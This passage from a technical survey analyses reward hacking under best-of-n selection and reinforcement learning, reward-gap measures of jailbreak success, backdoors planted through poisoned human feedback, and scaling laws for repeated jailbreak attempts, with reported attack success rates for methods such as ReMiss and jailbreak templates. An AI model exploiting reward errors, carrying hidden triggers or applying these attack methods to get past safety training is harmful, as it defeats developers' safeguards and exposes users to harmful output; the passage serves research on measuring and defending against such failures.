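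*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a reply of this kind to prove that the regret of best-of-n can grow in proportion to ε√n. For best-of-n without ties, the coverage coefficient C from the previous section is n²/(2n−1), or about n/2, so Huang and colleagues' limit on the error also grows with √n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall of true reward an inevitable property of a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n. The number of draws at which the fall begins depends on the reward model and can be larger than any provider would use.

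*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that draws N replies to a fixed prompt, removes those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring reply that remains. If a share ε of the replies is harmful, gets past the filter and outscores every safe reply, the system returns a harmful one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. When ε is 1%, this probability is about 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. Measuring the filter's average accuracy would not reveal this risk.

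They then drew 256 replies from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the replies, and a separate classifier judged whether the chosen ones were harmful. They counted only cases in which at least one reply passed the filter.

| Reward model used for ranking | Harmful choices at N = 1 | Harmful choices at N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
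| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The candidates and the filter were the same in both rows, so the ranking caused the difference. With either reward model, the lack of a safe candidate led to a harmful choice in only 1.6% of cases at N = 256. In the other harmful cases, the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. The Skywork model's errors on gibberish evidently didn't stop it from making selection safer on ordinary text.

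The Beaver result is weaker evidence of misspecification than it looks. Beaver's developers trained it to score helpfulness and used a second model to score harm, so its preference for detailed harmful answers may be close to what they intended. If so, the mistake was using Beaver to choose among replies that might be harmful.

Limiting C also limits how much selection can add to the filter's mistakes. If a share κ of the replies that pass the filter is harmful, Wachi and colleagues prove that the harmful share after selection is at most κ + √((C−1)·κ·(1−κ)). With κ at 1% and C at 2, this upper bound is about 11%, regardless of N. Their method based on this limit did better than best-of-N with Beaver. It did worse with Skywork, where 8.7% of its choices were harmful, because limiting selection also reduces the benefits of a good ranking.

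### When the KL penalty stops working

To prove that heavy-tailed errors let a model gain a large learned reward for almost no KL, Kwa and colleagues take the replies that score above some high value t and raise their total probability to c/t. Since these replies score at least t, the average score rises by about c. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A model can then raise its average score by one point by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally giving an absurdly overrated reply that scores above t. This requires a KL divergence of 0.014 when t is 1,000 and 0.00003 when t is a million. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t) instead, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 1 however large t is, so the KL penalty remains effective.

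Kwa and colleagues also analyse keeping only the replies that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone, and the chosen replies are no better on average than the reference model's.

As described in the previous section, the scores of real reward models looked light-tailed on sampled replies, but optimisation can still be unsafe if the size of the error depends on the quality of the reply. In an example based on one from Kwa and colleagues, true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward is exact except on replies within one standard deviation of the average, where it has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Strict selection then picks mediocre replies with large positive errors, so the chosen replies' true reward ends up at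 most 1 above the average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the declines that Gao and colleagues observed.

Light tails also don't rule out extreme scores, because there are so many strings. In the gibberish study, the gap between the best and worst of eight random strings implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. The search reached an average score of 43.8, which is then more than 70 standard deviations above the random strings' average. Under a bell curve, only about one string in 10¹¹⁷⁰ would score that high. But there are about 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ strings of 2,048 tokens, so more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ of them would still score that high, though no feasible amount of random sampling would find one. These exponents are very rough.

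### The exploration objection

The formula for ideal training assumes developers can adjust the probability of every reply directly. Real reinforcement learning scores replies that the current model writes and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model never writes the overrated reply, that reply is never scored, so training can't reinforce it directly.

Suppose a model can give only two replies, a refusal and a harmful reply that has probability *p* and scores *a* points more. Training then raises the log odds of the harmful reply at an average rate proportional to *a*·*p*·(1−*p*). When *p* is one in a million, this rate is about 10,000 times lower than when *p* is 1%. At that lower probability, a training run that samples eight replies on each of 10,000 occasions when the harmful reply is possible has about an 8% chance of sampling it even once, so most such runs would not raise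 its odds at all.

Drawing a single rare, high-scoring reply may not change the model much either. GRPO, the algorithm used in the gibberish study, takes the difference between each reply's score and the average for the same prompt, then divides it by the standard deviation of those scores. If seven replies tie and the eighth scores higher, the eighth counts as about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, whether its lead is 2 points or 200. This scaling removes the exponential advantage that the ideal formula gives to very large errors.

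This is a serious problem for the claim that training exploits reward errors on extremely rare replies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO stay well below the optimum, which is consistent with the objection, though some of the changes those algorithms made may also have increased KL divergence without increasing reward. Best-of-n has the same limitation because it can only choose from the replies it draws.

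### When generalisation removes this protection

Training updates a network's shared parameters, so making one reply more likely also makes similar replies more likely. Training can therefore lead the network to produce a reply that was once far too rare to sample.

Suppose a reward model overrates a style with five independent features, such as a particular opening or layout, and each feature occurs in one reply in 16. All five occur together about once in a million replies. If the reward model gives extra points only for the full combination, training will probably never find it. If it gives some extra points for each feature, training can make each one common, because about 40% of groups of eight replies contain any given feature. The full combination then becomes common as well, even if no early reply contained it.

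This works only if the reward rises along the way and the model carries over what it learns from one reply to the next. Both conditions were evidently met in the gibberish study, where Zhang and colleagues drew only eight replies per prompt during training. But their search had no KL penalty, and it started from scrambled text that already beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time, so about five of the 512 replies in the first training batch would have been successful. Ordinary training starts from fluent text and may have no such early successes near a harmful reply to build on.

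Gao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n searches close to the initial model, however many replies it draws. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the KL divergence from the initial model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Generalisation between prompts is another possible answer to the objection. If a reward model overrates detailed, confident answers to harmless questions, the language model can learn this style from many examples. It might then give more detailed answers to unusual harmful requests too, even if training never sampled a harmful reply. But a model that learns to refuse common harmful requests may also refuse rare ones. Which tendency is stronger depends on the model and its data.

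The reward errors that training can reach in these ways tend to be broad, with many partly overrated replies around them. Labellers and benchmarks are more likely to notice a broad error than a single overrated string. An isolated error is harder both for developers to find and for training to exploit.

Limited exploration protects less well against someone who searches for prompts. If training never samples a harmful reply, the model can't learn that the reply scores well, but training can't directly make the reply less likely either. Suppose a prompt unlike any in training makes the reference model comply. Unless refusals generalise to that prompt, the trained model will comply too, even if the reward model would have scored a refusal higher. The exploration objection therefore counts against the idea that training discovers hidden reward errors, but harmful replies may still survive because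 training never sampled them.

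## Reward gaps measured in jailbroken models

Outsiders rarely have the developers' reward model, so Xie and colleagues use the implicit reward instead and check whether it is wrong on prompts that work as jailbreaks. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are much weaker than current ones.

### From probabilities to a reward gap

For a harmless reply y⁺ and a harmful reply y⁻ to the same prompt, the reward gap (Xie and colleagues' name for it is ReGap) is the difference between their implicit rewards:

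gap = log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))

After ideal training, this equals the difference between the two replies' rewards divided by β.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain refusal a probability of 1% and a certain harmful reply 4%, and the trained model gives them 50% and 0.1%. Training has made the refusal 50 times as likely and the harmful reply 40 times less likely, so the gap is log 50 + log 40, or about 7.6. A negative gap would mean that training had made the harmful reply more likely relative to the refusal. Xie and colleagues treat a negative or near-zero gap as a sign of misspecification.

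Rearranging the definition gives the trained model's odds of the harmful reply against the harmless one:

π(y⁻|x)/π(y⁺|x) = π_ref(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) · e^(−gap)

An attacker can therefore raise the odds of a harmful reply by finding a prompt for which either the reference model favours that reply more strongly or the reward gap is smaller. Only a small or negative gap counts as misspecification.

### The planted-backdoor test

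Xie and colleagues first tried the measure on models with a known fault. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), malicious annotators mislabel some of the comparisons to plant a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model comply with any harmful request. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, they had to mislabel about 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive both reward-model training and the subsequent reinforcement learning.

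Xie and colleagues used five poisoned models, all based on Llama 2 7B, from a contest to find such triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest. For each prompt, Xie and colleagues took the model's reply without the trigger as the harmless reply and its reply with the trigger as the harmful one. They then added different phrases to the prompt and counted how often the reward gap was negative.

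| Text added to the prompt | Share of prompts with a negative gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 20% |
| A trigger planted in one of the other models | about 40% |
| The model's own trigger | about 99% |

The 99% is the figure in the paper's text. The rates for the five individual models run from 95.4% to 100% and average 97.9%.

Much of this near-perfect result comes from the design of the test. The harmful reply is sampled from the trained model at the triggered prompt, and the average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is the KL divergence, which is never negative. So the harmful reply gets a positive implicit reward on average, whatever it contains. The harmless reply comes from a different prompt, and the model gives it a very low probability once the trigger has made the model comply. A trigger that made the model answer in French would probably produce a similar rate if the French replies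 replaced the harmful ones.

Still, a strength of the test is that the reward was known to be wrong, because mislabelled comparisons had taught the reward model to prefer harmful replies after the trigger. Any useful measure of misspecification must detect this error, and the reward gap did, turning negative after the trigger.

The other two rows are more useful for judging false alarms. With nothing added to the prompt, the sampling favours the harmless reply, because here that reply is the one drawn from the model at that prompt. About a fifth of the gaps were still negative. With other models' triggers, the share of negative gaps ranged from 0.4% to 16.8% in one poisoned model and from 51.8% to 65.2% in another. Xie and colleagues take the high rates as a sign that some models are susceptible to triggers that nobody planted in them. That may be right, but it needs checking against how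 often those triggers produced harmful replies. If they rarely did, a negative gap is a poor warning sign in these models.

### Separating successful attacks from failed ones

Automated attacks usually try to minimise the target loss, which is −log π(y⁻|x) for a chosen harmful reply y⁻. Xie and colleagues found that many prompts with a low target loss (below 0.3) still failed, whereas those with a negative reward gap almost always succeeded.

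Xie and colleagues compare the reward gap with the target loss using the AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen successful attack ahead of a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The reward gap scored 0.97 and the target loss 0.82. The target model was Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot from 2023, and the attacks came from two automated systems. The requests were the test portion of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful target reply. The harmless reply was the model's own answer to the unmodified request, which for a safety-trained model is usually a refusal.

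This is a large improvement, but the gap has an advantage unrelated to rewards. By default, Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of words typical of refusals. The gap includes the probability of the original refusal, which the target loss leaves out. If an attack leaves that refusal likely, the gap stays high and the reply will probably contain one of the listed words. The gap and the success label therefore both depend on whether the model still refuses, and the gap might have scored just as well without the reference model.

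An easy test is to check how well the log odds of the two replies under the trained model alone, log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), separate successes from failures. These log odds contain everything in the gap except the reference model. If they also reached an AUROC of about 0.97, the result would support a claim about refusal probabilities and add nothing about rewards. The published comparison covers only the gap and the target loss.

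Keyword matching also counts replies that avoid the harmful request without refusing it as successful jailbreaks. One reply listed as a successful jailbreak of Llama 2 7B Chat answered a request for a tutorial on fraud with a script about the health benefits of golf. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) instead distinguishes the share of prompts that get any reply other than a refusal from the share that get a correct answer.

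Xie and colleagues repeated their comparison of attack systems with Llama Guard and GPT-4 as judges instead of keyword matching. Their system still performed best, so its lead didn't depend on the keyword judge. This check doesn't cover the AUROC, which was calculated from keyword labels.

### Attacks guided by the gap

Xie and colleagues' attack system, ReMiss, trains a language model to lower the target model's reward gap by adding readable text to a harmful request. They compared it with AdvPrompter, an earlier system that uses the target loss in a similar training procedure. The table gives attack success rates on the 104 test requests, with success judged by keywords.

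| Target model | ReMiss, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | ReMiss, 10 attempts | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 88.5% | 54.3% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 49.0% | 33.4% | 98.1% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 48.1% | 19.5% | 94.2% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.3% | 7.7% | 40.4% | 27.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.8% | 1.0% | 10.6% | 7.7% |

The two systems are mostly the same, so the new objective probably accounts for most of the gains. Unlike the old objective, it lowers the probability of the refusal and includes the reference model. An attack that only suppressed refusals might have made some of the same gains.

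An experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat seems to rule this out. When Xie and colleagues removed the reference model and searched only for prompts that made the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely, the success rate fell to 0%, whether they allowed one attempt or ten. The counts are small (10.6% of 104 requests is 11), and each figure comes from a single training run.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the reference model acts as a regulariser, which stops the search from lowering the refusal's probability at the expense of everything else. Another of their results supports this explanation. When they replaced the reference model with TinyLlama, a much smaller model that Llama 2 Chat was not trained from, the success rate with ten attempts was again 10.6%, although with one attempt it was zero. The log ratio of Llama 2 Chat to an unrelated model can't recover the reward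 behind Llama 2 Chat's training. If such a ratio guides the attack about as well, the attack's success is weak evidence that it exploits errors in that reward.

The search objective also differed from the gap by giving the target model's probabilities far more weight than the reference model's, because this worked better in practice.

Additions written for Vicuna 7B also worked on closed models. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with every test request within ten attempts, and GPT-4 complied with 22.1% on the first attempt. This would be surprising if the additions exploited errors peculiar to one model's reward, since another company trained the GPT models. The models might share the errors, particularly since Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. But many of the additions also used familiar devices, such as asking for a translation or the continuation of a document, which could make almost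 any language model more likely to comply.

### Does a negative gap explain anything?

The most serious objection to the approach is that it may be circular. Xie and colleagues compute the implicit reward from the trained model's behaviour, and a jailbreak is also an instance of that behaviour. Saying that the model gave a harmful reply because that reply had a higher implicit reward could then mean little more than that training had made the reply likely.

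The gap compares the trained model with the reference model, however, so it is not just a measure of the trained model's behaviour. In two hypothetical cases, the gap has the opposite sign from what the behaviour would suggest.

| | Reference model: refusal | Reference model: harmful reply | Trained model: refusal | Trained model: harmful reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply more likely | 0.01% | 20% | 1% | 20% | 4.6 |
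| Refusal more likely | 40% | 0.01% | 40% | 0.05% | −1.6 |

In the upper row, the harmful reply is 20 times as likely as the refusal, even though training shifted the odds toward the refusal. In the lower row, training shifted the odds toward the harmful reply, but the refusal is still 800 times as likely.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a real case of such a separation. They trained a small language model on comparisons between correct and incorrect routes through a network of points, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the model's implicit reward ranked the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a correct route.

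A negative gap means that the fine-tuned model leans further towards the harmful reply than the reference model does, so the jailbreak isn't due only to the reference model's existing inclination to comply with that prompt. This would be a good reason to measure gaps across many kinds of attack. But the gap only describes what fine-tuning did at that prompt. To explain why fine-tuning did it, we need evidence from outside the model's behaviour, such as the reward model's scores or the labels in the data.

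The main experiments also fit the theory poorly. They all use Llama 2 7B as the reference model, but Vicuna 13B, Mistral and Llama 3.1 were not fine-tuned from it. The AUROC of 0.97 therefore comes from a log ratio that, strictly speaking, is not the implicit reward of the model under attack. Vicuna's developers also fine-tuned Llama 2 on user-shared conversations without any preference training, so Vicuna has no learned reward that could be misspecified.

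Xie and colleagues answer this last point by arguing that supervised fine-tuning can also be written as KL-penalised optimisation of some reward. This is mathematically correct, but it is true of every fine-tuned model, including one whose developers never compared two replies. "Misspecified reward" then covers any unwanted effect of fine-tuning, which makes the claim that it causes jailbreaks much harder to refute.

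### Wrong reward or imperfect training

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats the usual definition, in which a training reward is misspecified if it fails to preserve the order of the true reward. Xie and colleagues describe this kind of fault when they blame a reward function that generalises badly to unusual prompts or was distorted by noisy labels. But they measure the trained model, whose reward gap can be negative even when the training reward is correct.

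Suppose the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful reply at every prompt, and β is 0.2. Ideal training would produce a gap of 2/0.2 = 10 everywhere. But at a prompt whose unusual format never appeared in training, the relative probability of the two replies might not change, which gives a gap of 0, or general helpfulness training might push the gap to −1. The reward model would have scored both replies correctly, but it was never applied to this prompt during training.

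Razin and colleagues provide evidence that this happens. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models, using the same comparisons and loss. The implicit ones were usually less accurate, especially on paraphrased or translated replies. They suggest this is because an implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens, so raising it for one reply may leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for another reply with the same meaning. An explicit reward model works from an internal representation of the whole text, which is more likely to be similar for the two replies. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, rather than the wording changing, the implicit models did as well or better.

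Jailbreaks often change the wording of a request but not its meaning. Implicit rewards do worst in a similar situation, though Razin and colleagues changed the replies, whereas an attacker changes the prompt. So even when the gap at a jailbreak prompt is negative, an explicit reward model might still have ranked the two replies correctly.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measures how often a preference-trained model gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. Many leading models of the time fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the rate that perfect optimisation on correct preferences would reach. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, rarely corrected the order of two replies that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Shortfalls this large make imperfect training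 a serious rival explanation for jailbreaks, although the study concerns preferences in general and not refusals.

Xie and colleagues' best defense is the backdoor test, in which the wrong labels certainly came before the negative gaps. The test shows that a wrong reward can produce negative gaps. For ordinary jailbreaks, however, a wrong reward has to be inferred from a negative gap, and the test can't support that inference because every model in it had a wrong reward. A fair control would be a model trained too briefly on a reward known to be right for the prompts in question. If its gaps also turned negative under attack, the measure could not distinguish a wrong reward from too little training.

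### Jailbreaks with positive gaps

Xie and colleagues plotted the reward gaps of four models on the AdvBench test requests, before and after an attack. Before the attack, the gaps were clearly positive in all four models. After it, the gaps in Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and Mistral dropped to around zero, and nearly half were negative. The gaps in Llama 2 7B Chat also fell, but stayed positive for every request. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, which fits the low success rate of attacks on that model.

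Even so, ReMiss succeeded against Llama 2 on 5 of the 104 requests with one attempt and on 11 with ten. By the measure's standard, none of these successes involved a misspecified reward, unless some of the gaps count as close to zero.

Mistral is probably another exception, like Llama 2. With one attempt per request, attacks on Mistral succeeded for 88.5% of requests. If fewer than half of Mistral's gaps were negative, and the plot shows the same attacks, then at least 38% of the requests produced a successful attack with a gap of zero or more. The AUROC can still be high, because it depends only on the order of the gaps, not on whether successful attacks have negative gaps.

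Some of these successes may be judging errors. The golf script was one of the successes against Llama 2, and a positive gap is correct for it. Other listed replies were mostly fiction or definitions of an offence. But at least one described ways to commit insurance fraud, so judging errors probably don't explain all of the successes.

A better defence is that each gap is measured on only one pair of replies. The harmful reply used was the target text from AdvBench, and the model may have written something quite different. With so many possible replies, the gap could be positive for the target text and negative for the model's actual reply. Using the actual reply instead would bring back the problem with the backdoor test, where a sample from the model gets a positive implicit reward on average. A fairer test would report the gap for each of several harmful replies from another source, such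 as human writers.

If the positive gaps are real, these attacks may have worked by changing the reference model's odds of refusing, as in the earlier example of a jailbreak under a correct reward. If a prompt makes the reference model refuse only once in 10,000 times and comply otherwise, the trained model still complies about 98.5% of the time even with a gap of 5 between every refusal and every harmful reply.

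It also matters which model kept its positive gaps. Llama 2 Chat's developers, unlike Vicuna's, trained it with learned rewards, and the reference model in the calculation really was its starting point. Of the four plots, this one matches the theory's assumptions most closely, and it has no negative gaps. One model can't settle the matter, particularly one that so few attacks defeated. (The sizes of the gaps can't be compared between models either. The plot for Vicuna 13B extends to about 100, and that for its close relative Vicuna 7B to about 4,000.)

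### Later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the AUROC comparison on a model released after 2024. The closest later test is in *Blink of an eye* (2025), which tries to detect jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using the ratio between the probabilities from an unaligned copy, fine-tuned to stop refusing, and those from the original aligned model. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of benign prompts, the ratio computed on the reply detected 0% to 10% of attacks, depending on which of seven kinds of jailbreak was used. The aligned model's probability of the reply, used alone, detected up to 57%.

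This is discouraging for likelihood ratios as detectors, but it doesn't test the reward gap directly. The method scores one text at a time, while the reward gap compares a harmful reply with a harmless one. The method also has to distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts, whereas Xie and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones.

How well a score appears to work can reverse depending on which prompts are compared. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, studied scores computed from a model's internal activity before it replies. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one score separated plain harmful requests from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.936. They then wrapped 100 harmful requests in jailbreak templates, 27 of which succeeded. The same score did far worse than guessing at ranking these 27 above the 73 failures, with an AUROC of 0.220. Similar reversals appeared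 in three target models and with two judges.

Xie and colleagues made the right comparison for their purpose, since they tested the gap directly against jailbreak success. But Luo and colleagues also found that even a score trained to predict success was less accurate outside its original setting. Its AUROC was 0.930 on the wrapped requests, 0.875 on a family of templates left out of its training, and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. The reward gap's 0.97 comes from one target model and two closely related attack systems, and might similarly fall on other kinds of attacks.

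## Harmful outputs that remain possible when a model refuses

How often a model gives a harmful reply depends on the harmful mass, the total probability of all harmful replies to the prompt. A reward gap doesn't measure this because it compares one refusal with one harmful reply. Greedy decoding can hide the harmful mass completely. If a model has a 60% chance of starting with a refusal and a 40% chance of starting with an agreement, greedy decoding always starts with the refusal, while sampling starts with the agreement 40% of the time.

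### Measuring harmful mass with a tree

Nobody can compute harmful mass directly, because it is a sum over every possible harmful reply of a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 4 · 10³⁷ possible replies of just eight tokens. Kapoor and colleagues approximate the sum with bounded continuation analysis, which follows only the most probable next tokens at each step. In their attack-search experiments, it keeps tokens until it has two or they cover 99% of the probability, whichever comes first, so the tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 branches after eight tokens. A judge model labels the text at the end of each branch, and the estimate is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful branches.

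The method doesn't rescale the probabilities it keeps, so whatever the tree leaves out counts as unknown. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the same judge would find in the full tree.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to four open models and 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench collection. Under greedy decoding, none of the models gave a harmful reply to any request. The researchers then wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and recorded the highest harmful mass that any template produced.

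| Model | Harmful mass, plain request | Harmful mass, worst template | Requests broken when sampling with templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

On plain requests, Mistral's harmful mass is about 100 times Llama's. Mistral is the only outlier, since the other three models are within a factor of two of each other.

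A small harmful mass on plain requests did not protect a model against other prompts. Mistral had by far the most harmful mass on plain requests, but less than either Qwen model under the worst template, which raised the Qwen models' harmful mass more than 200-fold.

To check whether the tree predicts real behaviour, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with each of the 18 templates and sampled 100 replies to each of the 540 prompts. A different judge model graded the replies. Prompts with more harmful mass tended to get harmful replies more often, with rank correlations from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for the larger Qwen model. For each request, choosing the template with the most harmful mass made harmful replies 2.6 to 7.4 times as common as choosing one at random.

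However, all 540 prompts used a template, so this check doesn't cover the small values on plain requests. Checking those would take many more samples, because at a harmful mass of 0.002, 100 draws have only an 18% chance of including a harmful reply.

### What eight tokens can miss

If two tokens cover 99% of the probability at every step, a tree of eight steps covers at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The tree can therefore miss up to 8%, which is about 20 times the harmful mass reported for the Qwen models on plain requests (0.004) and 40 times that reported for Llama (0.002). The difference between these two figures is too small to establish which of the models is safer.

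The tree can also miss much more than 8%. Where the two most likely tokens cover only 85% of the probability, the limit of two tokens applies first, and eight such steps keep 27% of the total. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails in this case. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) notes a similar asymmetry in searches for harmful replies above a likelihood threshold, since finding one proves that it exists but finding none doesn't rule out a harmful reply elsewhere.

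Eight tokens are also often too few to show whether a full reply is harmful. They are about six English words, often just enough for a model to agree or decline. A model can agree and then give only harmless generalities, or begin with a warning and then give the harmful details.

An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues suggests that harmful mass over eight tokens is better at finding promising prompts than at predicting whether a complete reply will be harmful. They used an automated attack that rewrites a request several times and keeps the most promising versions, which they chose by harmful mass instead of a judge's score. This found a working version about as often as the usual method, but the version with the most harmful mass often failed. Against a small DeepSeek-R1 model, 73.3% of runs found at least one working version, while the version with the most harmful mass worked in only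 31.7% of runs.

### Refusals that depend on chance

Sampling complete replies avoids the problem of short trees but can easily miss rare replies. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each at a temperature of 2, which greatly flattens the probabilities. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies were coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

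Some of these replies were harmless. About half of the prompts in the full test set were ones a model should answer, and models wrongly refuse some of those, so answering them is an improvement.

The failures also seem to cluster on certain prompts. If every refused prompt had lost its refusal independently in 8.1% of draws, ten draws would have broken the refusal at least once for 57% of prompts. Even the worst model stayed well below that. (Incoherent replies explain part of the difference, because they count as lost refusals but not as coherent answers.)

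*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. For 32% of prompts, the model's decision to refuse, partly comply or fully comply changed at least once. When a different judge classified the replies, the share was 27.3%. Most prompts got the same decision every time, so an average over all replies is a poor guide to how the model will respond to a particular prompt.

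### How success grows with more samples

Differences between prompts determine how attack success grows. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, start from the probability that a single reply to a given prompt is safe. Call it q, which is one minus the harmful mass. The chance of at least one harmful reply in k draws is then 1 − qᵏ, as before, and the attack success rate is its average over prompts:

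success after k draws = E[1 − qᵏ] = 1 − E[qᵏ]

The overall success rate after repeated draws is the average of the success rates for each prompt. Calculating it from the average harmful mass (the probability that a single draw is harmful) gives too high a rate when prompts differ. Suppose half the prompts have a harmful mass of 10% and the other half 0.01%. After 100 draws, nearly all of the first group and about 1% of the second have produced a harmful reply, so the overall success rate is about 50%. If every prompt had the average harmful mass of about 5%, the rate would be over 99%.

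After many draws, the prompts that remain unbroken are mostly those with the highest q. Let e^(−μ) be the highest value that q approaches on any prompt, and suppose that the share of prompts within a small fraction u of this value is c·u^ν. For a prompt at distance u from the top, q = e^(−μ)·(1 − u), and so qᵏ is about e^(−μk)·e^(−ku). Averaging e^(−ku) over prompts gives c·Γ(ν+1)·k^(−ν), where Γ is the gamma function. The share of prompts still unbroken is therefore about

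c · Γ(ν+1) · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

In the polynomial regime, some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, so μ is zero and only the power of k remains. With c at 1 and ν at 0.5, about 8.9% of prompts are unbroken after 100 draws and 0.89% after 10,000, so reducing that share tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws.

In the exponential regime, even the safest prompt has some minimum probability of a harmful output. If that minimum is 10% and the example's other values stay the same, only about 2 prompts in a million would produce no harmful output in 100 draws. The two regimes differ in whether the attack leaves any prompts almost perfectly safe.

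Halder and colleagues found both patterns in open models. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the highest safe probability was close to 1 without an attack and about 0.9 when they added an adversarial string to the prompts. Growth was also much faster with added strings than without in other models, including Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 32B. In a stronger closed model, growth stayed close to polynomial even under attack. The far end of the fastest curves is uninformative because the calculation couldn't resolve unbroken shares below about 0.1%.

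The two regimes can also be derived from a physics model of disordered magnets called spin glasses. In this model, texts are strings of +1s and −1s, and an adversarial prompt acts as a magnetic field that pulls them towards an unsafe cluster. Growth is polynomial when the field is weak and exponential when it is strong.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Testing every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute, and extrapolating accurately from a small test is hard. One method is to measure each request's success rate in 100 attempts and use it to calculate what would happen in 1,000. A request with no successes in the first 100 gets a rate of zero, so the calculation predicts that it will never succeed, however many attempts are made.

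Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters, here called a and b, to the number of successes for each request. The parameter a describes how common very low success rates are, and for many attempts N the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−a). It plays the role of ν in the polynomial regime. Their preferred estimate starts from the share measured after n attempts:

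unbroken after N = unbroken after n · (n/N)^a

If 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, about 8% should be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case the true rate was 88.6%; their method predicted 82.5% and the obvious method predicted 67.0%.

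Comparing attacks on a single attempt can also be misleading, because the attack that succeeds less often at first can succeed more often after repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a request's letters and capitalization succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained attack model on 75.2%.

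The fitted parameters describe a particular combination of requests, attack, model and judge. Feng and colleagues warn that changing the requests may change the parameters, so the parameter *a* isn't a fixed property of a model.

### A power law or a changing slope

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. Under a power law, making ten times as many attempts always reduces the unbroken share by the same factor. Biroli finds that this factor grows as attempts increase.

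The proposed alternative comes from the physics of particles escaping from traps. An attacker adds random noise to a prompt and samples a reply, which is harmful with probability

e^(−A − B/T)

Here T is the temperature, A is a barrier that depends only on the prompt, and B is a barrier that changes with each piece of noise. The formula is capped at 1. Five numbers describe how both barriers vary across prompts. Averaging over the noise gives each prompt a single success rate, and the logarithms of these rates approximately follow a bell curve. This distribution of rates has fewer extremely resistant prompts than a beta distribution, so the share of unbroken prompts eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N.

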